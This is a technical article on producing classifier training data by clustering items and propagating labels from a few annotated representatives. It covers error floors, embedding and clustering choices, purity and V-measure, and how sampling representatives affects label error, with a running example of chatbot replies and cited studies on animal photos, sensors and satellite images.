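# Labelling clusters by their representatives: annotation cost, label errors and classifier accuracy

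## What it means to label a cluster by its representatives

Labelling clusters by their representatives is a way to produce training data for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the labels usually come from annotators, people who read a text or look at an image and pick a category. To save annotators' time, a program first groups similar items into clusters. Annotators then label a few items from each cluster, called its representatives, and the remaining items get the same label without anyone looking at them. Researchers have used this method on plankton photographs, network logs, data from motion sensors in homes and figures from medical papers. It can remove most of the annotators' work, but it also mislabels some items, because clusters rarely match the annotators' categories exactly.

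The unit of annotation cost is the judgement, which is one decision by an annotator about one item or one cluster. The labelling budget is the number of judgements, or hours of annotator time, available to a project. The baseline for comparison is full manual labelling, in which an annotator judges every item individually.

### The procedure in five steps

Suppose a company has 10,000 replies from its chatbot and wants a classifier that recognises unacceptable ones. It would proceed like this:

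1. Embed. A model computes an embedding for each reply: a list of numbers, such that similar replies get similar lists.
2. Cluster. An algorithm puts replies with similar embeddings together. Each such group is a cluster. Say the company ends up with 100 clusters of 100 replies.
3. Judge. In each cluster, annotators judge one or more members on behalf of the rest. These members are the representatives.
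4. Propagate. The other members take the label that the judgements gave to their cluster. A label that an item received this way, without an annotator looking at it, is a propagated label.
5. Train. The classifier learns from all 10,000 replies as if people had labelled each one.

With one representative per cluster the company pays for 100 judgements, against 10,000 for full manual labelling.

In *DISCOVER*, Karpekov, Iyer and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method on sensor data from three homes. They divided the data into windows of 20 consecutive readings and embedded them with a language model that they had trained further on sensor events, treating each event as a word. They then sorted each home's windows into 20 clusters and picked the five windows per cluster that the model had assigned with the most confidence. Two raters judged each of the resulting 300 windows, making 600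 judgements for homes that had produced about 2.9 million sensor readings. Each cluster took the most common label among its five windows. Training a classifier on the labels was optional. The researchers wrote the labels back onto the original timeline, where they can be used to follow a resident's habits over months.

### The cluster assumption

Propagation makes sense only if items in one cluster tend to share a label. This cluster assumption comes from library search. C. J. van Rijsbergen, in *Automatic Classification*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook on information retrieval, stated what he named the Cluster Hypothesis, that "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests". Computers of the time could not compare every request with every document, so Gerard Salton had proposed computing one representative for each group of documents, comparing the request with the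 representatives, and opening only the promising groups. One comparison stood in for many, much as one judgement does in labelling. Van Rijsbergen also cited R. M. Hayes, who had written that grouped documents are "treated as identical until they are examined individually", as are items that share a propagated label.

Salton expected the shortcut to make search results worse. Van Rijsbergen thought it could improve them if the hypothesis held for the collection, and he proposed a test. It measures how similar pairs of documents are when both are relevant to a request, and compares that with pairs in which only one is relevant. Clustering can help if the relevant pairs are clearly more similar, but it can do little if the two distributions overlap heavily. A labelling project could run the same test on a few hundred hand-labelled items before it commits to propagation.

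Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones, restated the hypothesis in terms of classes. In *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) say that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. They describe one of the field's earliest methods as running a clustering algorithm and then using labelled points to assign a class to each cluster. The assumption allows a class to spread over many clusters, so acceptable replies about cooking need not resemble acceptable replies about tax. It requires only that different classes seldom share a cluster. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through a region where few items lie, since a boundary through a crowded region would cut a cluster in two. For example, they note that a handwritten digit halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be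 a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes.

Digits are an easy case. Whether a chatbot's reply about medication is acceptable can depend on a single dose, and a reply with the wrong dose may be very close in the embedding to one with the right dose. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien state that the distribution of the items has to carry information about the label, and that where it does not, unlabelled data can even make predictions worse. So whether the assumption holds depends on both the embedding and the labelling question. The same 100 clusters could be almost perfect for labelling replies by topic and poor for labelling them by acceptability.

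### One representative, several, or the whole cluster

The variant that requires the least labelling uses one representative per cluster. *Which Types of Heterogeneity Matter for Root Cause Localization in Microservice Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to failures in cloud software, where the label is the component that caused the failure. An engineer labels each cluster's medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to all the others, and the rest of the cluster inherits that label. One untypical medoid or one mistake by the engineer can therefore mislabel most of a cluster. Engineers checked the inherited labels by hand-labelling 15 other members of each cluster, chosen at random. The inherited labels were right 86% of the time on one test system and 64% on the other. Because the engineers sampled 15 members from every cluster regardless of its size, small clusters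 count as much as large ones in these figures, and the share of all failures with a wrong label could be somewhat different.

Other projects, such as that of Karpekov and colleagues, label several representatives and give the cluster the majority label. *ALPHA* (2025) does the same for network logs, with a language model as the annotator. *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation* (2021) uses thresholds instead. Annotators check a random sample of machine-drawn object outlines from each cluster, and the algorithm accepts the whole cluster if the share of good outlines is high enough, discards it if the share is low enough, and splits it otherwise. Checking several representatives multiplies the annotation work, but disagreement among their labels shows that the cluster contains more than one kind of item, which a single label cannot show.

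In the remaining variant, annotators see the whole cluster on screen. For *BIOMEDICA* (2025), a collection of figures from scientific papers, two clinicians and five scientists looked at 2,000 clusters of images and answered questions about what most of the images in each had in common. The project then copied the answers to the individual images. Some tools also let annotators correct the cluster. In the annotation program *LOST* (2019), the annotator removes images that do not belong in the group, and the rest get one label. *MorphoCluster* (2020), built for plankton images, lets annotators revise the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy before naming them.

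Judging a whole cluster takes more work than judging one item. The BIOMEDICA team chose its number of clusters so that no annotator would need more than 48 hours, with at most 1,000 clusters each, which allows almost three minutes per cluster. Counting judgements therefore understates the work this variant takes, and measuring the work in hours is fairer.

Unlike all three variants, a similar method trains the classifier only on the labelled representatives. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2003) did this for text. They clustered the documents about which the current classifier was unsure, asked the user to judge those at the cluster centres, and retrained the classifier on the answers. Using clustering only to choose documents for the user to judge avoids propagation errors, but it leaves the classifier with far fewer examples. In the chatbot case, it would train on 100 replies with human labels instead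 of 10,000 replies with some wrong labels. Wang and colleagues write that adding propagated labels gave them better results than using human labels alone, though they expect exceptions. The size of that gain is unclear because their component-by-component tests do not include a version without propagated labels.

### The error that propagation cannot avoid

The number of wrong propagated labels depends first on how mixed the clusters are. A cluster's majority label is the true label that most of its members have, and its purity is the share of members with that label. A cluster is mixed if its purity is clearly below 100%.

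Let there be N items, and let cluster k hold nₖ of them with purity pₖ. Whatever single label the cluster receives, it is wrong for every member whose true label differs. The majority label makes this share as small as it can be, namely 1 − pₖ. Weighting each cluster by its share of the data gives the total:

share of wrong labels = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (1 − pₖ)

The sum equals one minus the purity of the whole clustering. *Evaluation of clustering* (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2008) illustrates this standard measure with 17 documents in three clusters. The clusters hold 6, 6 and 5 documents, of which 5, 4 and 3 respectively belong to their cluster's most common class. Purity is therefore 12/17, or 0.71, and majority labels would be wrong for the other 5 documents, or 29%.

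For the chatbot replies, suppose that the 100 clusters have this make-up:

| Clusters | Replies | Truly unacceptable | Purity | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 all acceptable | 7,500 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 all unacceptable | 500 | 500 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 mixed | 2,000 | 400 | 80% | 400 |
| All 100 | 10,000 | 900 | 96% | 400 |

Each mixed cluster holds 1% of the data, and 20% of its points get the wrong label, which is 1% × 20% = 0.2% of the data. Over 20 such clusters, this adds up to 4%. The calculation assumes that every cluster gets its true majority label. Annotators' mistakes and randomly chosen representatives from outside the majority class usually add more errors.

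When every reply takes its cluster's label, judging more representatives cannot bring the share of wrong labels below 4%. It makes the vote more likely to find the majority label, but that label is still wrong for the minority. Even if annotators judged all 100 replies in a mixed cluster, a single label would be wrong for 20 of them. A project can let each judged reply keep its own label, but this corrects only the judged replies. If annotators judge five replies drawn at random from a mixed cluster, on average one is unacceptable and gets the right label. Of the other 95, on average 19 are unacceptable and get the wrong label, which is still 20%.

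All 400 errors are unacceptable replies labelled as acceptable. The data contains only 900 unacceptable replies, so propagation has mislabelled 44% of the category that the company wants to catch, which the overall figure doesn't show. Wrong labels in training data are called label noise. The noise is random when errors fall on items by chance, such as a tired annotator's slips, and structured when they consistently fall on the same kind of item. Errors from mixed clusters are mostly structured, which matters for the classifier trained on them.

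*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) provides a measured error floor. In its best-documented setting, the algorithm grouped 12,000 photographs of birds and mammals into 70 clusters on average and left 137 images unplaced. Labelling each cluster and each unplaced image once would take 207 judgements, about two thirds of them for the unplaced images. If each cluster takes the label of its most common species, 94.6% of the clustered images are labelled correctly, so the error floor is 5.4%. People also make errors when they label every image. In Snapshot Serengeti, a large wildlife photography project, individual experts were right 96.6% of the time and the pooled answers of volunteers 97.9%. The two projects used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that on clear pictures of animals the floor can be within a few percentage points of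 the human error rate.

A working project doesn't have the true labels that were used to compute the benchmark's floor. Its team has to estimate the error from an audit sample, which they draw at random after propagation and have annotators label by hand.

### An early formal version

The formula assumes that each cluster gets exactly one label. Nguyen and Smeulders had already developed a model that relaxes this assumption in *Active Learning Using Pre-clustering* (2004). In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items annotators label next. Algorithms at the time usually chose the item whose classification was least certain. Nguyen and Smeulders also wanted to favour items at the centres of dense clusters and avoid repeatedly labelling items from the same cluster.

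Their model has two parts. An ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability P(y | k) that the medoid of cluster k has label y. It learns from the items labelled so far and covers every medoid, including those that no annotator has judged. The other part is what they call a local noise model. It treats each item as a randomly displaced copy of some medoid cₖ, with displacements that follow a Gaussian bell curve of width σ:

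p(x | k) ∝ exp(−‖x − cₖ‖² / 2σ²)

From this and the sizes of the clusters follows P(k | x), the probability that item x belongs to cluster k. An item can thus belong partly to several clusters. Its label probability is the average over the medoids, weighted by membership:

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(y | k) × P(k | x)

For an item deep inside one cluster, nearly all the weight falls on one medoid, and the item takes that medoid's label. Near a border between clusters, the model can give an item a different label from its nearest medoid's. Suppose a reply belongs 60% to a cluster whose medoid is acceptable with probability 0.55, and 40% to a cluster whose medoid is acceptable with probability 0.05. Based on the nearer medoid alone, the reply would be labelled acceptable. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so the model labels it unacceptable, because the more distant medoid's probability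 is much further from 0.5.

Members of one cluster can therefore get different labels, so the label error rate can fall below the 4% floor. This helps only at the edges of a cluster, though, and an unacceptable reply in the middle of a mostly acceptable cluster still gets the wrong label.

Nguyen and Smeulders tested the method on 2,500 images, some of them faces, and on handwritten digits, with up to roughly 3.5% of the images labelled. It made fewer errors than random selection, selection of the least certain item, and the method of Xu and colleagues. The advantage was largest when half the images were faces and shrank when only 125 of the 2,500 were, because the faces were then too few to form clusters of their own. The method may therefore help less with finding rare items such as unacceptable replies. Once labelling the large clusters was no longer improving the classifier much, the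 algorithm clustered the data again into smaller ones. Smaller clusters can reduce the minimum rate of label errors, but they require more judgements. As Manning, Raghavan and Schütze point out, purity reaches 100% when every item has a cluster to itself, but the company would then need all 10,000 judgements again.

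## Forming clusters that match the labels

Most errors in propagated labels originate before annotation begins, when the team chooses an embedding, perhaps compresses it, picks a clustering algorithm and sets the number of clusters. These choices determine how mixed the clusters are and how many judgements annotators must make. The embedding usually matters most, because the algorithm can group items only by similarities that the embedding captures.

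### What the embedding treats as similar

Yamada and Zhang (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models*, use three reviews to explain why one all-purpose embedding cannot suit every question. One review calls a camera a favourite, another complains that a smartphone takes poor pictures, and a third praises the best fish its writer ever had. The camera review belongs with the smartphone review when grouped by product, but with the fish review when grouped by opinion. They clustered Amazon reviews and compared the clusters with two sets of labels, the product category and the rating. The scores are V-measures, where 100 means the clusters coincide with the labels and 0 means they contain no information about them.

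| Embedding | Match with category | Match with rating |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, trained without labels | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B), prompted for a one-word summary | 9.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B), prompted for one word about the wanted aspect | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| E5, trained to follow instructions | 37.4 | 37.6 |

The SimCSE clusters followed the product more than the opinion, while clusters from the one-word summaries did the opposite. People who use an off-the-shelf embedding therefore can't assume they know which property its clusters will follow. Yamada and Zhang's method, which names the wanted aspect in the prompt, improved both scores. Even the best scores stayed below 40, so many of these clusters must have been heavily mixed.

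The chatbot company's replies may cluster by topic when the label concerns tone. Suppose the 900 unacceptable replies are the rude ones, spread evenly over 100 topic clusters, so that each cluster holds 91 acceptable replies and 9 rude ones. If each cluster takes its majority label, all 10,000 replies are labelled acceptable, and the classifier is trained on no examples labelled unacceptable. Each cluster would still look coherent to an annotator, who might see a hundred replies about tax. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (2014) points out that research on text clustering has mostly aimed at topics, though a user may care about mood or sentiment instead.

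Instructing an embedding model to represent a particular property doesn't always produce clusters that match it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems, aiming to group them by reasoning style. An ordinary embedding grouped the solutions by content, into problems about time and distance, money, and counting objects. An embedding model explicitly instructed to represent reasoning style produced nearly the same three groups.

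Their remedy was to discard the irrelevant parts of the embedding. A sparse autoencoder converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each position tends to correspond to a concept people can name. The researchers kept the 500 positions whose names were closest to "step by step reasoning". The new clusters separated solutions that proceed by "first" and "then" from solutions that argue with "so" and "since", and from plain calculations. On 960 synthetic news paragraphs with known topic, sentiment, time frame and style, the filtered embedding also matched each property better than the alternatives, which kept reflecting topic instead. But it takes more computation than an ordinary embedding and isn't optimised for measuring similarity. *ClusterLLM* (2023) instead has a language model compare sentences according to a written instruction,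 for example by deciding which of two sentences is closer to a third in the wanted respect.

Images have the same problem. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered 26 image datasets using models trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Photographs of house numbers were grouped more by the colour and font of the digits than by the digit itself. Models trained with ImageNet's labels formed better clusters on datasets resembling ImageNet, while models trained on the images alone did better on images unlike ImageNet's, such as satellite images and tissue samples. A model's accuracy on familiar images is therefore a poor guide to how well it will cluster an unusual collection. Van Rijsbergen's test with pairs of labelled items would compare candidate models more directly.

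### Compressing the embedding

An embedding often has about a thousand dimensions, and clustering algorithms tend to work badly with so many. Many projects therefore reduce the number first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. UMAP and t-SNE are instead designed to keep each item close to its nearest neighbours, even if this distorts the distances between items that are far apart.

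Lowe and colleagues got the best clusters after UMAP with every algorithm except one that has a similar step built in. Keeping 5 dimensions or 200 made little difference, and they recommend 50. t-SNE is practical only for two or three dimensions. It also stretches dense clusters and squeezes sparse ones, so some of the gaps in a t-SNE map come from the method and not from the data. This distortion is acceptable for labelling if the clusters turn out pure, but the distances between them don't mean much.

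### How the algorithms work

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. It starts from that many provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chalmers' *Text clustering* gives an example with reviews of six kinds of product, so the programmer asks for six clusters. In most projects, people don't know the number and rely on rules of thumb.

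Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops at a chosen number of clusters, or when the closest pair is further apart than a chosen distance. The merges form a tree, so the company could inspect 100 clusters and then go back down the tree to 200 without starting again. The standard algorithm needs a lot of memory for large collections because it compares every pair of items, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 replies and 500 billion for a million. Lowe and colleagues recommend k-means for such collections.

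Density-based algorithms group items in crowded regions. DBSCAN counts the neighbours of each item within a fixed radius. Items with enough neighbours are core items, and core items within that radius of each other join the same cluster. A single radius rarely suits both dense and sparse clusters, so HDBSCAN clusters the items at all radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. Its main setting is the minimum cluster size.

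The algorithms differ in how they treat items that fit no cluster. K-means and hierarchical clustering put every item into some cluster, so a reply unlike any other still gets the label of the nearest one. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN leave such items out as outliers, which annotators then have to judge one by one. This keeps the clusters purer, but the extra work can cancel out what clustering saved. Lowe and colleagues found that HDBSCAN often left out half of a dataset, which for the chatbot company would mean 5,000 extra judgements.

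In their comparison, hierarchical clustering with the true number of classes came first by a small margin, and HDBSCAN came last. However, their scoring treated all outliers as one mixed cluster. That is too harsh for a labelling project, where annotators label each outlier separately, so outliers raise the annotation cost rather than lower accuracy.

### Purity against the number of judgements

Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, because the most common label in each part covers at least as many of that part's items as the original cluster's majority label does. The number of correct labels therefore stays the same or rises, but each split requires at least one more judgement.

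How much a split helps depends on how well it separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Each of the company's 20 mixed clusters holds 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable replies. Suppose the algorithm divides each cluster into a group of 75 acceptable replies and a group with the other 5 and all 20 unacceptable ones. This requires 20 extra judgements and reduces the number of wrong labels from 400 to 100. If the algorithm instead divides each cluster into two halves, each with 40 acceptable and 10 unacceptable replies, the 20 extra judgements leave the number of wrong labels at 400.

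Purity alone is therefore a misleading target, because it doesn't account for annotation cost and is perfect when every reply has its own cluster. It is also high for any clustering of data in which one label dominates. Since 91% of the company's replies are acceptable, a single cluster containing every reply would have a purity of 91%. The 100 clusters achieve 96%, which is only five percentage points higher.

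The V-measure avoids both problems but introduces another. It combines two quantities, homogeneity (h) and completeness (c), each between 0 and 1:

h = 1 − H(labels | clusters) / H(labels)

c = 1 − H(clusters | labels) / H(clusters)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(labels) is the uncertainty about an item's label before one knows its cluster, and H(labels | clusters) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows it. Homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty that the clusters remove. Completeness is the same calculation with labels and clusters swapped, and it is high if all items with the same label are in the same cluster. V equals the normalised mutual information that Manning, Raghavan and Schütze recommend for weighing quality against the number of clusters. The clustering of their 17 documents has a purity of 0.71 but a V of only 0.36.

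For the chatbot replies, a single cluster has a homogeneity of 0, as it should. The 100 clusters have a homogeneity of 0.67, which reflects the missed unacceptable replies much better than their purity of 96% does. But their completeness is only 0.04, because two labels are spread over 100 clusters. This brings V down to 0.08, even though the clustering lets the company label 96% of its data correctly with 100 judgements. Spreading a label over several pure clusters takes a few more judgements but doesn't reduce accuracy. For a labelling project, the number of judgements and the error rate for each label are more useful to report than V.

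All these measures need true labels, which aren't yet available when a team chooses the number of clusters. One substitute is the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Lowe and colleagues found that it closely tracked agreement with the true labels, especially after UMAP. They advise checking it against a small labelled sample, since nobody had yet validated it for planning annotation. A high score also doesn't show that the clusters match the intended labels, since house numbers grouped tightly by font would score well too.

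If the right number of clusters is unclear, it is usually safer to ask for too many. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) deliberately overestimates the number, because several clusters can take the same label. With too few clusters, some labels are never assigned. If 30 equally common species share 15 clusters, at least half of the images must get the wrong label.

### A benchmark on animal photographs

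*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, by Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted, is the most thorough test of these choices for labelling. They collected photographs from 23 camera-trap projects, cropped them to the animal, and had an ecologist check the results. This gave 139,111 crops of 30 bird and 30 mammal species. They ran the test on ten random subsets of the bird images and ten of the mammal images, each with 200 images per species, or 6,000 in all. They combined five embedding models with five compression methods and four clustering algorithms.

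The embedding model made a large difference. Averaged over all settings, DINOv3, which learned from general images without labels, had a V-measure of 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predecessor DINOv2 reached 0.769, and the other three models scored between 0.597 and 0.652. These three included BioCLIP 2, even though it was trained specifically on pictures of organisms.

Compression mattered even more in this comparison. t-SNE averaged 0.737 and UMAP 0.729, while the next best method scored 0.480 and PCA 0.372. The researchers reduced everything to two dimensions, though, and PCA probably loses most of the information at that size. With HDBSCAN, compressing DINOv3's embedding by t-SNE raised the score from 0.819 to 0.943. UMAP matched t-SNE when it kept eight or more dimensions.

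The choice of algorithm had the most visible effect on annotation effort. The table shows results for DINOv3 with t-SNE. Its last column adds up the clusters and outliers for one bird subset and one mammal subset, which together contain 12,000 images.

| Algorithm | Clusters (birds / mammals) | Outliers | V-measure | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 33 / 37 | 0.9% / 1.4% | 0.948 / 0.939 | 207 |
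| DBSCAN | 256 / 247 | 28% / 29% | 0.668 / 0.668 | about 3,900 |
| Hierarchical, given the true number | 30 / 30 | none | 0.961 / 0.954 | 60 |

The fourth algorithm, a Gaussian mixture model, represents each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud. It did about as well as hierarchical clustering when given the true number of species. That number is usually unknown in practice, so Markoff and colleagues recommend DINOv3, t-SNE and HDBSCAN. This combination cut 12,000 judgements to 207, with 94.6% of the clustered images labelled correctly.

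This accuracy is slightly below what people achieved in Snapshot Serengeti, but within the 83.4% to 97.9% range found across three volunteer projects. Experts in another study disagreed on 39% of photographs of two similar lynx species. The researchers acknowledge that they counted labelling actions rather than time. Checking a cluster may take longer than checking one photograph, although several pictures of the same animal can make it easier to identify.

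The remaining errors are concentrated in a few species. About half of the species formed a single, nearly pure cluster. But wolves often shared clusters with black-backed jackals, and the takahē, a New Zealand bird, often shared clusters with the similar-looking swamphen. On average, only 58% of the images in a takahē photograph's cluster showed takahē. A shared cluster can take only one name, so most or all of the images of one of the two species in it are mislabelled. This noise is structured, so a classifier trained on these labels could learn to confuse the two species.

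Equal numbers of images per species are also unrealistic. Clustering still worked well when species had between 20 and 200 images. When the most common species had thousands, HDBSCAN with its original minimum of 15 images per cluster split them into many clusters, producing 415 for the 30 bird species, with 14.2% outliers. Raising the minimum to 150 images reduced this to 36 clusters and 4.7% outliers. Homogeneity barely changed, from 0.977 to 0.971, so most of the extra clusters had required more judgements without making the labels much better.

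A higher minimum cluster size is bad for rare species, because one with fewer than 150 images can no longer have its own cluster. With t-SNE, about 60 to 74% of such species ended up among the outliers, where an expert would see them. With UMAP, only 22 to 48% did, and the rest were hidden in clusters of similar species. A company looking for rare unacceptable replies should prefer to have them among the outliers, even though this requires more judgements.

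In a further test, the researchers split the images into far more clusters than there were species. One of them inspected 643 of these small clusters, from seven species. The clusters were almost entirely pure, and in 46% of them the images shared a visible trait. In 26% the trait was biological, such as young animals or dark fur, and in 20% it concerned the picture, such as infrared light or a snowy background. These shares are rough because only one person inspected the clusters, but they show that the same embedding contains several possible groupings. Species is just the most prominent of these at around 30 clusters.

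These results probably reflect favourable conditions. Cropping removes much of the background, and backgrounds can disrupt clusters. In Lowe and colleagues' tests, the match with the true labels was 10 to 21 percentage points lower when objects were placed on a background from another image chosen at random than on one from an image of the same class. Most of the 60 species are also easy to tell apart. When Lowe and colleagues used older models to cluster images of 10,000 plant and animal species, the clusters accounted for at most 10% of the information in the species labels.

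### Land cover in satellite images

A project can also discard clusters that look mixed before annotators see them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask Clustering-based Annotation Engine for Large-Scale Submeter Land Cover Mapping*, for satellite images of five Chinese cities with categories such as road, tree and building. A ready-made model first drew the outlines of objects, called masks. The researchers then trained an embedding model, without labels, to produce similar embeddings for different views of the same mask.

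They ran DBSCAN within areas of 3 × 3 image tiles, because neighbouring objects of one category tend to look alike. Houses in a village, for instance, often have the same roofs. They then ran it again on the masks that were still unlabelled, using areas of 5 × 5 tiles, which can bring together objects too scattered to form a cluster in a smaller area.

Next, the purity filter used an existing land-cover model to predict a category for every mask, and kept a cluster only if a large enough share of its masks had the same prediction. Annotators then labelled the remaining clusters, with the predicted category as a suggestion. The filter needs no human labels, but it measures agreement among predictions, not true purity. If the model consistently mistakes bare land for road, a cluster that mixes the two can pass.

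Annotators labelled 8,057 clusters containing 539,512 masks, an average of 67 masks per cluster. When the researchers left out their own training of the embedding, only 5,026 clusters containing 317,848 masks passed the filter, so 41% fewer masks received a label.

Models trained on the cluster labels classified between 85% and 92% of the pixels correctly, depending on the city. With the same annotation budget, accuracy was 24 to 28% for individual masks and 13 to 16% for hand-drawn outlines. Chen and colleagues assumed how much work each label takes rather than timing it, counting one action for a cluster or a single mask and four for a hand-drawn outline. If checking a cluster of 67 objects takes ten times as long as clicking on one object, the competing methods should have had ten times as many labels. The test labels also began as predictions by a model trained on the cluster labels.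 Annotators corrected them, but any mistakes they missed would favour the cluster method.

The researchers also trained models on cluster labels plus images in which annotators had corrected every object. In five held-out test districts, these models reached 86 to 92%, compared with 80 to 89% for models trained on cluster labels alone. Part of the gain may come from objects that the clustering or the filter had left out, since the corrected images also include the difficult cases.

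## Choosing representatives and deciding a cluster's label

After clustering, a project has to choose which members of each cluster to show annotators and how to combine their answers into one label. These choices determine how close the project gets to the error floor and whether anyone notices that a cluster is mixed. Most projects show annotators members near the centre, which often reveal the majority label but are a poor guide to how much of the cluster shares it.

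### Central, outlying and random members

The simplest choice is the member nearest the centre, such as the medoid in the cloud-failure study by Wang and colleagues. Other projects take several central members. These are typical of the cluster, so annotators can usually name them quickly, but they also resemble one another. In *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a language model six yes-or-no questions about film reviews and user profiles. For all six questions, two texts were less likely to get the same answer the further apart their embeddings were. Members near the centre are close to each other, so their labels tend to agree even when members further out have a different label.

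Suppose one of the chatbot company's mixed clusters has 75 acceptable replies around its centre, with 5 acceptable and 20 unacceptable ones further out. Five central replies would all be acceptable, so the cluster would get its majority label but look 100% pure. Five replies from the outer 25 would include four unacceptable ones on average, so a vote would probably give the whole cluster the wrong label. Of the three methods, only drawing five replies at random from all 100 gives an unbiased estimate of purity. Every reply then has the same chance of selection, so the share of acceptable ones averages the true 80%.

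Minority items often lie at the edge of a cluster. *A3S* (2024), a clustering method in which people judge whether pairs of items belong together, relies on the observation that outliers usually sit in a cluster's outer regions and that impure clusters are more spread out. It first tests how densely the members are packed, and uses central items in these judgements only if the test suggests a purity above 70%. But minority items can also be in the middle, as a reply with the wrong dose of a medicine might be. If the most central reply is one of the 20 unacceptable ones, the 80 acceptable ones get the wrong label.

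Some projects choose members that differ from each other. In *TopicMerge* (2026), a language model names clusters of documents after reading, for example, 32 members that lie as far apart as possible, because members near the centre might over-represent the core theme. Such a sample shows a cluster's range but over-represents unusual documents. After labelling the medoids, Wang and colleagues' engineers used the remaining budget to label outliers that belonged to no cluster, and then the members farthest from each medoid. This gives difficult cases correct labels, but it can't measure purity either. *Clustering with Fast, Automated and Reproducible assessment applied to longitudinal neural tracking* (2020) warns that sampling near boundaries causes serious bias, and recommends sampling within clusters to measure purity.

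A project can combine the two approaches. Annotators first look at a few central members to learn what the cluster is about, and then judge randomly chosen members. Only the randomly chosen members are used to estimate purity.

### What one random representative costs

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the different labels in a cluster. A random representative has label j with probability pⱼ. The whole cluster then takes label j, which is wrong for a share 1 − pⱼ of the members. Averaging over all the labels that the representative might have gives:

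expected share of wrong labels = Σⱼ pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. For a mixed cluster with 80% acceptable and 20% unacceptable replies, the expected share of wrong labels is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, compared with 0.20 if the cluster always gets its majority label. The company's 20 mixed clusters hold 20% of the data, so one random representative per cluster gives 0.20 × 0.32 = 6.4% wrong labels overall.

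These 640 errors consist of 320 unacceptable replies that the company misses and 320 acceptable ones that it flags. On average, 16 of the 20 mixed clusters get the label "acceptable", which is wrong for 20 replies in each. The other four get the label "unacceptable", which is wrong for 80 replies in each. Each mixed cluster labelled "unacceptable" instead of "acceptable" adds 60 errors, so the actual total can easily be about a hundred higher or lower.

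Labelling several representatives and taking a majority vote makes it less likely that a cluster gets the minority label. If q is the chance that the minority label wins the vote, the expected share of wrong labels in a mixed cluster is 0.20 + 0.60 × q, since a wrong vote raises the share from 20% to 80%. The table's figures are calculated as if the draws were independent, so the last three columns are slightly too high for clusters of only 100 replies.

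| Random representatives per cluster | Total judgements | Minority label wins in a mixed cluster | Wrong labels overall | All representatives in a mixed cluster agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 6.4% | always |
| 3 | 300 | 10% | 5.2% | 52% |
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 4.7% | 33% |
| 11 | 1,100 | 1% | 4.1% | 9% |

Going from one representative to five takes 400 more judgements and removes about 170 errors. The next 600 judgements remove only about 55 more, because the error rate cannot fall below 4%.

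It can therefore be better to spend extra judgements on more clusters. In *Coincidence, Categorization, and Consolidation* (2019), a study of sound recognition, labelling one randomly chosen member per cluster worked better than labelling several members in each of fewer clusters with the same budget. Instead of making five judgements in each of 100 clusters, the company could make one in each of 500 smaller clusters. That would give fewer errors if the replies now in mixed clusters ended up in clusters with an average purity of at least 87%, assuming the pure clusters stay pure. If the smaller clusters were just as mixed as the old ones, the error would return to 6.4%.

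### Why agreement is weak evidence of purity

A second reason for judging several members is to find out whether a cluster is mixed. Different labels show that it is, provided the annotators made no mistakes, but matching labels are much weaker evidence that it is pure. In a cluster where 80% of replies are acceptable, five random replies will all be acceptable 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so about a third of the company's mixed clusters would look pure.

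Five random representatives always agree in a perfectly pure cluster, but they also agree about a third of the time in a mixed one. Of the company's 100 clusters, all 80 pure ones and about 7 of the 20 mixed ones would be unanimous. About 8% of the unanimous clusters would then be mixed, compared with 20% of all clusters. That share is fairly low mainly because most of the clusters were pure to begin with. If half of them had been mixed, a quarter of the unanimous ones would be mixed too.

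It takes 14 random representatives to bring the chance that they all have the same label below 5% in a cluster that is 80% pure. For a large cluster that is 95% pure, it takes 59. These numbers don't apply to central members, which can all have the same label in a mixed cluster if the minority lies further from the centre.

A few judgements also give only a rough estimate of purity. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the purity and m is the number of random members judged. For an 80%-pure cluster, this is 18 percentage points with five members and 4 points with 101. The most common label in a small sample is not always the cluster's majority label, so its share overestimates purity on average. For the same cluster, the share averages 81% with five members and is always 100% with one.

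### Majority votes without a minimum

Karpekov and colleagues gave each cluster of smart-home sensor readings the label with the most votes and required no minimum share. Their 15 raters, who had never worked with such data, watched replays of sensor activity on a floor plan and chose a label from a menu, or "Other" if none applied. Two raters labelled each of a cluster's five central windows, so every cluster received ten votes.

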